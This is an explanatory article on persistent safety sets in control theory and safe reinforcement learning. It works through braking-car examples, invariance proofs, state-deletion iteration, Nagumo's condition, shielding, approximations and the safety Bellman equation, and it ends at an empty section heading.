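# Persistent safety sets: the states from which a safe action always exists

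## Why is it not enough for a state to be safe now?

A persistent safety set contains the states from which a controlled system, such as a car, a robot or a software agent, can stay within its safety constraints forever if it acts suitably. This set is usually smaller than the set of states that break no constraint now. The concept comes from control theory and viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay inside given limits. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents to collect reward, now use it too.

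A state can satisfy every constraint now and still lie outside the persistent safety set. Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) straight at a wall 60 m away, with no room to swerve, and its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which here is 900/12 = 75 m. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so it violates no constraint, but it will crash whatever the driver does. Braking fully now would only reduce the impact speed to about 13 m/s. To avoid the crash, the driver had to brake fully by a point 15 m back, which the car passed half a second ago.

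Aircraft have the same problem. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 m from the lead aircraft. Just beyond 30 m, the wingman obeys the rule but may be flying too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. A check of the present distance also misses the factors that Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, lists as deciding whether a mobile robot has a safe continuation: the robot's dynamics, actuator limits and sensor range, and the motion of the obstacles.

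### States, policies and constraints

The state s describes the system completely enough to predict what can happen next. For the car, it consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. At each time step the agent takes an action a (for the car, a braking rate between 0 and 6 m/s²), and the dynamics turn the state and action into a next state s′. Deterministic dynamics are a function, s′ = f(s, a). Random dynamics, as on a road that may be icy, give a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in every state.

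A constraint function h turns the safety requirement into a number, and h(s) ≤ 0 means that the constraint holds in state s. For the car, h(s) = −d will do. It becomes positive only when the car has moved past the position of the wall. (Some authors, Hobbs and colleagues among them, flip the sign.)

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward r(s, a) and looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. A value function gives this expected discounted sum for each starting state. A separate cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 accounts for safety. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, describe the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy must maximise expected discounted reward while keeping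 expected discounted cost within a threshold.

A CMDP can represent the wall by assigning a cost of 1 to every state where h(s) > 0. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a constraint averages the danger of each moment over the whole run, although a vehicle has to keep its distance from other traffic at all times. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 for a crash at step 200 counts as about 0.13. A policy that crashes at that step in one run out of ten therefore has an expected cost of 0.013, which a threshold of 0.02 would allow. A threshold of zero would rule the policy out, since costs are never negative and cannot cancel out. Thresholds above zero make sense where some cost is tolerable, and they need a safety set of their own. For a wall, the requirement is h(s) ≤ 0 at every step.

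### How the sets nest

Four definitions follow from that requirement. In each of them s₀ is the starting state and sₜ the state after t steps.

- The **constraint set** contains every state with h(s) ≤ 0. For the car this means d ≥ 0, at any speed.
- The **feasible region of a policy** π contains the states from which π keeps h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- The **persistent safety set** contains the states from which at least one policy does so. For the car this means d ≥ v²/12.
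- A **dead end** is a state from which no sequence of actions can prevent an eventual violation.

The feasible region of any policy lies inside the persistent safety set, because a state that this policy keeps safe is a state that some policy keeps safe. The persistent safety set lies inside the constraint set, because a state that can be kept safe at every step must be safe at step 0. Both inclusions can be strict. Suppose a cautious driver always brakes, but never harder than 3 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s then takes 900/6 = 150 m, and at this speed the sets differ as follows.

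| Distance at 30 m/s | Constraint holds now | Gentle braking (3 m/s²) avoids the wall | Some policy avoids the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 m | yes | no | yes |
| 60 m | yes | no | no |

A better policy would prevent a crash at 100 m, but no policy can prevent one at 60 m. This distinction matters especially for learning systems, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's feasible region typically starts small and grows during training. The region can never grow beyond the persistent safety set.

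Dead ends inside the constraint set are also why the obvious safety rule, "take any action that causes no violation at the next step", fails. Yang and colleagues consider a car that follows another and has to keep a positive gap at the next time step only. At a very high speed, the car can easily satisfy this rule for a while, but it then reaches a state in which every action ends in a collision at the next step. The car in front of the wall has the same problem. At 110 m and 30 m/s, it can hold its speed for one second and arrive at 80 m, where it can still brake in time. If it holds its speed for another second, it arrives at 50 m, where it still satisfies the constraint but can no longer avoid a crash. An action is therefore admissible only if the constraint can still be met at every later step, which means that the next state must also have an admissible action.

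### Why invariance is enough

Control theorists use invariance to establish that a state can be kept safe without examining infinitely many future steps. A set is forward invariant under a given policy if the system, once inside, never leaves while it follows that policy. Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance has no meaning without a controller. A set is controlled invariant if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, so this property depends only on the dynamics and the available actions.

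For the car, the set d ≥ v²/12 contains the states where the margin, d − v²/12, is at least zero. At 80 m and 30 m/s the margin is 5 m. One second of full braking takes the car 27 m forward and slows it to 24 m/s. It then has 53 m left and needs 48 m to stop, so the margin is still 5 m. Full braking keeps the margin constant until the car stops, so the set is forward invariant under the policy "brake fully", and therefore controlled invariant. The set is not forward invariant under the policy "hold the speed", because after one second the car has travelled 30 m and the margin is −25 m.

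Now let C be any controlled invariant set that lies inside the constraint set, and let the system start in C.

1. In each state of C, choose an action whose next state is also in C. These choices make up a policy, and C is forward invariant under it.
2. The starting state is in C, so the next state is in C, so the one after that is in C, and the same step carries over to every later time.
3. All states in C satisfy h(s) ≤ 0. The constraint therefore holds at every step, for ever.

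Checking a single step guarantees safety at every step. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) applies this argument to a vehicle with a series of speed levels. For each level, the controller stores the distance the vehicle needs to stop from that speed. When the free road ahead shrinks to this distance, the vehicle brakes to the next lower level, where it again has enough room to stop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses set invariance as its working definition of safety for the VISTA F-16 test jet.

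The persistent safety set is itself controlled invariant. From any state in the set, some policy satisfies the constraint forever. After one step under that policy, continuing with it still satisfies the constraint forever, so the new state is also in the set. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) use this step in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* to prove that the feasible region of a policy is forward invariant under that policy. The three-step argument shows that the persistent safety set also contains every controlled invariant subset of the constraint set, so it is the largest such subset.

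A smaller controlled invariant set is useful in practice because it gives an equally strict guarantee and the largest set is hard to compute. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation needed to find the largest set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. However, a controller that uses a smaller set has to avoid some states that are in fact harmless.

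But a controller cannot always keep the car within a smaller part of the persistent safety set. Consider the states with a speed of exactly 30 m/s and a distance of at least 75 m, all of which are in the persistent safety set. At 75 m, the only action that avoids the wall is full braking, which changes the speed and so takes the car out of this smaller set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) similarly notes that not every subset of the state-action pairs that lead into the persistent safety set can serve as a constraint on the controller.

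Staying in the set also doesn't require always taking the safest action. Yu and colleagues point out that the agent has to do so only in states on the boundary. A driver 200 m from the wall can pursue other goals and has to brake fully only when the margin reaches zero.

### When the dynamics are random

Under random dynamics, one action can lead to several next states, so the next state must lie in the set with probability one. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include this requirement in their definition of an invariant set. They prove that the states from which violations are avoidable with probability one form the largest controlled invariant subset of the constraint set. The proof requires a constraint set that includes its boundary, a closed and bounded set of actions, and dynamics in which a small change of state or action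 shifts the distribution of next states only slightly.

The system must stay inside the set with probability one at each step because even small risks add up. If the chance of leaving is zero at each step, it is zero over all steps together. If it is 0.1% at each step, the chance that the system is still inside after 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

Randomness also allows a state in the constraint set to be neither persistently safe nor a dead end, which is impossible under deterministic dynamics. Suppose the car is 80 m from the wall at 30 m/s, with a 1% chance that ice has halved its braking power, in which case it needs 150 m to stop. No policy avoids the wall with probability one, so the state is outside the persistent safety set. But it isn't a dead end either, because full braking works 99% of the time.

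In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) assume noise of unlimited size. This rules out statements about an infinite future, so they require only a high probability of safety over a finite number of steps. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter. It treats disturbances as an adversary's moves and includes a state only if some policy avoids failure against all of them.

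### One set, many names

The literature has no agreed vocabulary, as Eisele and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both complain. The least consistent term is "safe set". Yu and colleagues use it for the states that satisfy the constraint now, while Hobbs and colleagues use it for a subset of those states that is forward invariant under a controller. In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), the largest safe set is the persistent safety set. Eisele and colleagues would call a car "safe" but not "viable" if it has rolled onto a slope too steep for its engine and has not crashed yet. Work that treats safety as a game against disturbances, such as *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), uses another term, the winning set. The terms in the left-hand column below avoid the ambiguity.

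| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint set | The constraint holds now | Safe set (Yu and colleagues), allowable set (Hobbs and colleagues) |
| Persistent safety set | Some policy keeps the constraint for ever | Viability kernel (viability theory), maximal controlled invariant set (control theory), largest feasible set (Yu and colleagues) |
| Feasible region of a policy | This policy keeps the constraint for ever | Feasible set of a policy (Yu and colleagues), policy-dependent feasible set (Hao and colleagues) |
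| Dead end | No sequence of actions prevents a violation | Unrecoverable state (Brahmanage and Kumar) |

"Admissible" also has more than one meaning. Hobbs and colleagues apply it to any control input within the actuators' limits, and Yang and colleagues to any action that leads to a state where the constraint holds. The driver at 60 m still has admissible actions in both of these senses, but has none if "admissible" means that the constraint can still be met forever after the action.

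## How is the set of persistently safe states found?

A controller has to know the persistent safety set to tell which actions are admissible. The standard method for finding this set starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state in which all actions break the constraint at the next step. It then deletes every state in which all actions lead to a violation or to a deleted state, and repeats this step until no such states remain.

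The mathematics began in continuous time with Mitio Nagumo, who in 1942 found a condition on the boundary of a set that determines whether a differential equation has solutions that stay inside the set. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) analysed the deletion method in discrete time, for systems with controls and unknown disturbances. Meanwhile, Jean-Pierre Aubin and his co-authors built viability theory on Nagumo's condition, and the lecture notes *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) open with it. By then invariant sets had spread through control theory, and *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed their uses in constrained control, robustness analysis, synthesis and optimisation.

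### Deleting states round by round

Let K₀ be the constraint set. Each round keeps the states that have an action leading back into the current set:

Kᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Kᵢ : f(s, a) ∈ Kᵢ for at least one action a }

A state belongs to Kᵢ exactly when some sequence of actions satisfies the constraint now and at the next i steps. This holds for K₀, which contains the states that satisfy the constraint now. If it holds for Kᵢ, then a state that satisfies the constraint can keep satisfying it for i + 1 more steps exactly when some action leads into Kᵢ, so each round extends the guarantee by one step.

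If the state space is finite, the method finds the persistent safety set after finitely many rounds. The proof has three parts.

1. *The method stops.* Every round either deletes at least one state or changes nothing. If K₀ has N states, at most N rounds can delete something, so there is a round n after which Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ.
2. *Kₙ is controlled invariant.* Round n + 1 deletes nothing, so every state in Kₙ has an action that leads to a state in Kₙ.
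3. *Kₙ contains every other controlled invariant subset of the constraint set.* Let C be such a subset. It lies in K₀. If it lies in Kᵢ, then each of its states has an action leading into C, hence into Kᵢ, and survives the next round. C therefore survives all the rounds and lies in Kₙ.

The persistent safety set is the largest controlled invariant subset of the constraint set, so it equals Kₙ. If Kₙ is empty, no policy can satisfy the constraint forever from any starting state.

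A simple program checks every action of every state in every round. A faster one keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that still lead to a surviving state. When it deletes a state, it lowers the count of each state that leads there, and it deletes any state whose count reaches zero. It handles each transition only once.

The method has to start from the whole constraint set, because a further round would also leave some sets smaller than the right one unchanged, such as the empty set. *Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set or "Encircling the Square"* (Raković and Fiacchini, 2008) gives a less trivial example with two variables that must both stay between −3 and 3. At each step the first variable halves and then receives a disturbance of at most 1, and the second shrinks by a fixed factor. The whole square is invariant, but the line segment on which the second variable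 is zero is also a fixed point of the iteration. A program that started from this segment and tried to add states would never add the rest of the square, because a state off the segment gets closer to it at every step without landing on it.

### A car with whole-number speeds

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a car is at distance d from a wall and has speed v, both whole numbers. At each step the driver picks a new speed v′, which is v − 1, v or v + 1 but never negative. The car then moves v′ units closer, so the next state is (d − v′, v′). The constraint is d ≥ 0.

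Take v = 4. K₀ contains every distance from 0 up. To survive one step, the driver does best to brake to 3, which uses 3 units of distance, so K₁ requires d ≥ 3. To survive two steps, the car must still have 2 units left when it reaches speed 3, so K₂ requires 3 + 2 = 5. K₃ requires 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The step after that brings the car to a halt and uses no distance, so the requirement stays at 6. The same calculation for other speeds gives these minimum distances:

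| | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| K₂ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| K₃ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| K₄ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Braking is always the safest choice here, because a slower car covers less distance now and never needs more later. The final requirement is therefore the distance the car covers while braking at every step, (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1, and the persistent safety set is d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. This set is controlled invariant because a car in it that brakes to v − 1 has at least v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 left, which is the distance required at the lower speed.

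For example, round 3 deletes the state (5, 4). Braking from there takes the car to (2, 3) and then (0, 2), which both satisfy the constraint, but the next step takes it to −1.

With the final set in hand, finding the admissible actions takes one comparison per action.

| State (d, v) | New speed | Next state | Distance needed there | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 3 | (3, 3) | 3 | yes |
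| (6, 4) | 4 | (2, 4) | 6 | no |
| (6, 4) | 5 | (1, 5) | 10 | no |
| (10, 4) | 3 | (7, 3) | 3 | yes |
| (10, 4) | 4 | (6, 4) | 6 | yes |
| (10, 4) | 5 | (5, 5) | 10 | no |

None of these six actions violates the constraint at the next step. Holding the speed at (10, 4) is admissible but uses up the whole reserve. It leads to (6, 4), from which the driver must brake at every step, through (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1), until the car stops at the wall.

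The method thus yields a choice of safe policies, which Bertsekas considers an advantage because a designer can pick the one that is best in other respects. He also proves that if a policy that changes over time can keep the system in a region forever, then so can a policy that depends only on the current state.

### What can go wrong with infinitely many states

If the car has no top speed, the method never stops, because round i still raises the requirement at speed i + 1. Even so, the requirement at any given speed stops changing after finitely many rounds, and the states that remain after every round are exactly those with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

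In worse cases, a state remains after every round even though no policy can keep the system safe from there. Suppose a drone on the ground has to take off now and can never land again. Its operator may choose a battery with any whole number n of units. The drone uses one unit per step, and the constraint is that the charge never falls below zero. The state in which the drone is in the air with n units is removed in round n + 1. The state on the ground remains after every round, because for any number of steps there is a battery that lasts that long, but no battery lasts forever. The intersection of all the sets Kᵢ therefore contains only the state on the ground, and no action from that state leads back into the intersection.

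Bertsekas describes the intersection as the states from which, for any number of steps fixed in advance, some policy can guarantee that many safe steps. The policy may have to depend on that number, as the choice of battery does. In one of his examples, with a single state variable, the intersection is not empty, but no policy can keep the system in the region forever from any state.

This failure cannot occur when the number of actions is finite, even if there are infinitely many states. If a state survives every round, then for each i it has an action that leads into Kᵢ. Since there are finitely many actions, one of them must lead into Kᵢ for infinitely many i. The sets shrink from round to round, so this action leads into all of them, and the next state survives every round too. The intersection is therefore controlled invariant. This argument covers the car without a top speed, which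 has at most three actions in any state.

With infinitely many actions, Bertsekas needs compactness, which for sets of real numbers or vectors means that they are closed (they include their boundary) and bounded. For each round, he considers the set of state-action pairs that lead back into the current set Kᵢ. If these sets of pairs are compact and not empty from some round on, the intersection of the sets Kᵢ is the persistent safety set. This is because actions that work for longer and longer horizons then have a limit point, which is itself an available action that works for every horizon. The sets Kᵢ also converge to the persistent safety set, so enough rounds make the error as small as desired.

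He shows that the condition holds if the constraint set and a fixed set of actions are both closed and bounded, the next state is a continuous function of state and action plus a disturbance, and no round empties the set. Wang and Zhang's proof for random dynamics relies on similar assumptions. The drone example doesn't meet these assumptions because the batteries have no maximum size. If the maximum were N units, round N + 2 would also delete the state on the ground, and the method would correctly return the empty set.

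### Nagumo's condition for continuous time

A system that moves continuously has no next state, so the condition for staying in a set uses its velocity instead. Suppose the state x changes according to x′ = f(x), where f is continuous, and let K be a closed set. Nagumo's theorem, as Aubin presents it, states that at least one solution from every point of K stays in K for a while if and only if the velocity f(x) lies in the contingent cone of K at every point x of K. If solutions cannot run off to infinity in finite time, they can stay in K forever. The contingent cone at x contains the directions that don't lead straight out of K. More exactly, a direction v belongs to it if there are arbitrarily short steps h for which the distance from x + hv to K is negligible compared with h. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced this cone independently around 1930.

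At an interior point the velocity can have any direction, so the theorem constrains it only on the boundary, where it must point inwards or along the edge.

The condition guarantees that at least one solution stays in the set, but others from the same starting point may leave. For example, the set K = {0} satisfies the condition for x′ = √|x| because the velocity at 0 is zero. One solution stays at 0 forever, but x = t²/4 also starts at 0 and leaves at once. Aubin calls a set viable if at least one solution from each starting point in it stays, and invariant if all of them do. For closed sets, the two properties coincide whenever each starting point has only one solution.

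A controlled system has several available velocities at each point. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990) builds on Haddad's viability theorem, which requires only that one of these velocities lies in the cone. The theorem assumes that the available velocities form a compact convex set at each point (so any mixture of two of them is also available), that this set doesn't jump outwards from one point to the next, and that it grows at most linearly with the state.

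The braking car from the previous section shows the condition at work. Its distance d falls at rate v, and its speed falls at a rate a between 0 and 6 m/s². The constraint set d ≥ 0 fails the test. At d = 0 with v > 0, the distance is shrinking whatever the driver does. For the set d ≥ v²/12, the margin d − v²/12 changes at the rate

−v + va/6 = −v(1 − a/6).

The margin is zero on the boundary and must not fall there. For a moving car, only full braking (a = 6) keeps the margin from falling, and it moves the car exactly along the boundary. The set therefore passes this test, which does not require solving the equations of motion.

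However, moving exactly along the boundary leaves no room for error. In *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, Livesay (2025) gives disturbances and imperfect models as reasons to study how robust invariance is. The Dubovitskij-Miljutin cone is stricter than the contingent cone because it contains only directions that still lead into the set after any sufficiently small change of direction. Full braking at the boundary moves the state in a direction that is not in this cone.

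Roboticists still use Nagumo's condition. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, apply it to a robot arm that learned from human demonstrations. Their set contains the poses from which the arm's camera can see the goal and the learned policy can recognise it. A recovery controller changes the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the velocity pointed into the set. On a real robot in an uncluttered scene, it raised the success rates of two policies from between 55% and 70% to about 85%. But they assume that the arm can move in any direction at any moment, so an inward velocity is available everywhere. A car cannot do this, which is why the condition is hard for it to satisfy. Their results are better evidence that keeping a learned policy near familiar views helps than that the method solves the braking problem.

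Deleting states also takes more care in continuous time. Frankowska and Quincampoix cut out a small ball around each boundary point at which every available velocity points outwards. They observe that removing only the points themselves would change nothing for an ordinary solid region, because the set must stay closed and closing it puts the points back. The ball's radius depends on how far the available velocities are from the cone, how large velocities can get and how quickly they vary from place to place. The radius is small enough that the ball never touches the viability kernel (the persistent safety set), and Frankowska and Quincampoix prove that the remaining sets shrink to exactly that kernel. If the constraint set is bounded and the kernel is empty, nothing remains after finitely many rounds, which proves that no starting state is safe.

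### Disturbances turn the problem into a game

So far each action has led to one known next state. Suppose now that a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, also affects the outcome, and that only the range of its possible values is known. An action then counts only if every possible next state lies in the current set:

Kᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Kᵢ : there is an action a such that f(s, a, w) ∈ Kᵢ for every possible w }

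Bertsekas already defined the iteration in this form. The proof for finite state spaces carries over if "an action that leads into the set" is replaced with "an action whose possible next states all lie in the set".

The controller has to choose before it knows w, which limits what it can guarantee. Similarly, a goalkeeper who must dive before the shot cannot guarantee a save, even though every shot has a right side to dive to.

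In the whole-number example, suppose that a moving car may slide one unit further than planned at any step. Braking from speed 4 then takes up to 4 units at the first step, 3 at the next, 2 at the one after that, and none at the last, when the car comes to rest. Over the rounds, the required distance at speed 4 rises 0, 4, 7, 9 instead of 0, 3, 5, 6. In general, the final required distance at speed v is v − 1 more than it was without sliding. The state (6, 4) is no longer in the set. At (10, 4) the driver now has to brake, because holding the speed could lead to (5, 4), which is outside the set. If the car could slide even while standing still, the set would be empty, since the car might lose a unit of distance at every step forever.

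Computer scientists describe the same calculation as a safety game between the controller and an adversary who picks the disturbance. The controller wins if the constraint holds forever. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, and the rest form the losing set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use such a game to repair a controller that has failed a safety check. They search for a safe action after which every region the system might enter next also has a safe action, and so on for the required number of steps.

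In reinforcement learning, this game is the basis of *shielding*. An engineer writes down a model of everything that matters for safety and solves the game before training. The shield either gives the agent a list of admissible actions, or lets the agent choose and replaces an inadmissible action with an admissible one. For the car that never slides, the shield would leave the agent one action at (6, 4) and two at (10, 4). The agent can learn by trial and error which of the two earns more reward, and it doesn't have to crash to learn to avoid the wall.

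A shield protects only against the next states its model includes. If the engineer leaves out sliding, the shield permits braking to 3 at (6, 4), but a single slide then takes the car to (2, 3), where it needs a distance of 3 even if it never slides again. An engineer can guard against this by including more disturbances in the model. But the game doesn't account for probabilities, so a slide that happens once in a million steps shrinks the winning region just as much as one that happens every day.

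### The cost of exact answers

Most physical systems have continuous states, and the direct way to apply the method to them is to divide the state space into a grid of cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the computation soon becomes prohibitive. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 cells, four variables require 100 million, and six require 10¹², which take up a terabyte of memory at one byte per cell. A drone described by its position, orientation and the rates of change of both has twelve variables and requires 10²⁴ cells, too many for any computer to handle. The program must also try every action and every disturbance in each cell.

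For linear systems with flat-sided constraint sets, a computer can store each set as a list of inequalities instead of using a grid. Raković and Fiacchini warn that the method may still take many rounds and that the sets may become complicated. Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, so no algorithm can solve every case.

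### Inner and outer approximations

In practice, engineers often approximate the persistent safety set. An inner approximation lies entirely within the set. If it is also controlled invariant, a controller can keep the system safe by keeping it inside the approximation. An outer approximation contains the whole set and some states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Any state outside it is therefore not persistently safe, but being inside it doesn't show that a state is safe.

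Stopping the deletion method early gives an outer approximation, which contains every persistently safe state but may also include unsafe ones. In the car example, someone who stops after two rounds will treat (5, 4) as safe, and the car crashes three steps later. The continuous-time procedure of Frankowska and Quincampoix also gives outer approximations, since its sets all contain the viability kernel. Raković and Fiacchini note that none of the sets before the last round is invariant, so an engineer who runs out of computing time has no usable set.

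One proposed remedy applies to linear systems without a control input, such as a machine whose controller is already fixed. It starts from a small invariant set S that shrinks to at most θ times its size at each step, with θ < 1, even under the worst disturbance. Round k enlarges S by a further factor of 1/θ and intersects it with Kₖ. Each resulting set is invariant. The sets never get smaller, and they reach the largest invariant set after finitely many rounds. An engineer can also bound the number of rounds beforehand. Suppose S just fits inside the constraint set and would have to be four times as large to cover it. If θ = 0.8, seven rounds are enough, because 0.8⁻⁷ is about 4.8.

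Inner approximations can also be built from simple shapes. For linear systems whose controls and disturbances have ellipsoidal limits, Bertsekas computes an ellipsoid that the system never has to leave and a linear feedback law that keeps the system inside it. This works if some linear feedback can stabilise the system and the control limits are wide enough. The designer must still check that the ellipsoid fits inside the constraint set. The ellipsoid is described by a symmetric matrix, which has only 78 distinct entries for twelve state variables.

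A poorly chosen shape leaves out some safe states. Fiacchini, Tarbouriech and Prieur (2011), in *Polytopic control invariant sets for differential inclusion systems*, look for invariant sets with flat sides, which makes the calculations tractable but somewhat conservative. In their first example, the uncontrolled state circles around the origin, so a disc of any radius centred there is invariant without control. A diamond centred on the origin is controlled invariant only if its corners are at most 2 units from the centre, because the limited control cannot keep the state inside a larger one.

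A grid can produce a set that is too small or too large, depending on how the program treats a cell that contains both safe and unsafe states. The braking car needs 75 m at 30 m/s, so a cell that covers distances from 70 to 80 m contains both. The program produces an inner approximation if it keeps a cell only when a single action takes every state in it, under every disturbance, into cells that it also keeps. Kresse and colleagues apply the same caution by enclosing all possible next states in boxes that may be too large but never too small, so their method can fail to certify a safe controller. A program that keeps a cell whenever some state in it might reach another kept cell produces an outer approximation.

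Finer grids reduce the error. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995) prove in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case* that the viability kernels of suitable discrete-time systems converge to the continuous-time kernel, and that suitable finite sets of points can replace the constraint set in the limit. But convergence doesn't establish whether a particular cell on a given grid is safe. An engineer who runs both the cautious and the generous program can determine this for every cell on which the two agree, and can use the remaining computing time to refine the cells on which they disagree.

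## How can a value function describe the same set?

Deleting states round by round determines only whether each state is in the set. A value function gives each state a number that also measures how much safety margin the system has left. Reinforcement learning already estimates value functions from experience, so learning methods can use the set in this form even without a model of the dynamics.

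### The worst moment of the best run

For a policy π, let V_h^π(s) be the largest constraint value anywhere on the run that starts in s:

V_h^π(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ), with s₀ = s

When policy π starts from state s, every step satisfies the constraint if and only if V_h^π(s) ≤ 0. The states that meet this condition form the feasible region of π. The safety value function V_h*(s) is the smallest value of V_h^π(s) that any policy achieves.

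The persistent safety set is exactly the set where V_h* ≤ 0. If V_h*(s) ≤ 0, the policy that achieves this value satisfies the constraint forever from s. Conversely, if some policy satisfies the constraint forever, its worst value is at most zero, so the minimum over all policies is too. This argument works only if some policy attains the minimum. If the available policies had worst values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the values would approach zero even though every policy broke the constraint. This cannot happen with finitely many actions.

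For the braking car, V_h* = v²/12 − d. At 30 m/s and 60 m from the wall, the value is +15, because the car would need another 15 m of road to stop. At the same speed and 200 m from the wall, it is −125, because a driver who brakes at once stops 125 m short of the wall.

The whole-number car from the previous section can change its speed by at most one unit per step, so it covers v(v − 1)/2 units while braking from speed v. With h = −d, its safety value is V_h*(d, v) = v(v − 1)/2 − d. The value is −4 at (10, 4), 0 at (6, 4) and +1 at (5, 4), where h is still −5.

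From a state in the set, an action is admissible when the next state has V_h*(s′) ≤ 0. At (10, 4), braking leads to a value of −4, holding the speed to 0, and accelerating to +5, so braking and holding the speed are admissible. A controller designed only for safety picks the action whose next state has the lowest value. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for different robots, defines the best avoidance policy this way.

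### The safety Bellman equation

The worst moment of a run is either now or later. Under deterministic dynamics, the later part is a new run from the next state s′, and the best worst value from there is V_h*(s′). The present value h(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the agent can only minimise the later part:

V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V_h*(s′) }

This is the safety Bellman equation. At (5, 4), the three actions lead to values of +1, +5 and +10, so the equation gives max{−5, 1} = 1.

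Value iteration also reproduces the deletion method. It starts with V₀ = h and computes Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max{h(s), minₐ Vᵢ(s′)} in every state. Vᵢ(s) is the lowest achievable maximum of h over the present and the next i steps, and the states with Vᵢ ≤ 0 are those in Kᵢ. At (5, 4) the successive values are −5, −2, 0 and +1. The value becomes positive in round 3, when the deletion method removes the state.

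### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control theorists had a continuous-time version long before reinforcement learning took it up. Over a very short time step, the value changes by the step length times its rate of change, ∇V·f(s, a). Putting this into the Bellman equation and subtracting V(s) gives the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

max{ h(s) − V(s), minₐ ∇V(s)·f(s, a) } = 0

Both terms must be at most zero, and at least one must equal zero. So some action always keeps the value from rising, and while the worst moment still lies ahead (V > h), no action can lower the value. For the moving car, the first term is −v²/12. The rate in the second term is v(1 − a/6), which full braking reduces to zero, so the equation holds. Nagumo's condition uses the same rate with the opposite sign, but only on the boundary of the set.

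The value function often has kinks where it has no gradient. Mathematicians therefore work with viscosity solutions, which allow for kinks. In the discrete-time game against disturbances, minₐ V(s′) becomes the smallest value the controller can guarantee. If the whole-number car may slide one extra unit per step, the value at (6, 4) rises from 0 to +3.

Engineers had already applied the method to many small systems when *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed it. Larger systems run into the grid problem. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous state variables.

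### A maximum and a sum answer different questions

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards or costs, but safety needs a maximum, which measures how bad the worst moment is rather than how much damage accumulates. If one run breaks the constraint by 3 units at a single step and another breaks it by 1 unit at each of ten steps, their maximums are 3 and 1, while their sums are 3 and 10.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove that if costs are never negative, a policy's expected discounted cost is zero exactly when the policy is persistently safe. Because this sum is zero in every safe state, it doesn't measure the margin of safety, whereas the safety value falls from −4 at (10, 4) to −94 at (100, 4).

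Outside the persistent safety set, the sum of violations can be a better guide than the maximum. If a robot starts 3 units inside a forbidden zone, its maximum violation is at least 3 whatever it does, so leaving at once scores the same as staying at that depth forever. Ganai and colleagues object that the maximum allows any number of smaller violations and does not change when behaviour improves at any moment other than the worst. When the system is outside the set, their method minimises the discounted sum of violations. They prove that, under deterministic dynamics and with a discount factor close enough to 1, this brings the system back to the set whenever a return is possible.

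Hsu and colleagues compared the two objectives for a particle that has to reach a target without touching obstacles. The additive version gave a reward at the target and a penalty in the obstacles. With a penalty of 1, it did reasonably well, although its paths often passed close to the obstacles. It failed to steer around two thin obstacles from the region below them. The version based on the worst value needed no penalty and got most starting points right. The comparison was not quite even, because the additive version used a discount factor of 0.95 and the other used 0.9999. Some of the difference may come from how heavily each discounted later outcomes.

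### Why the exact equation is hard to learn

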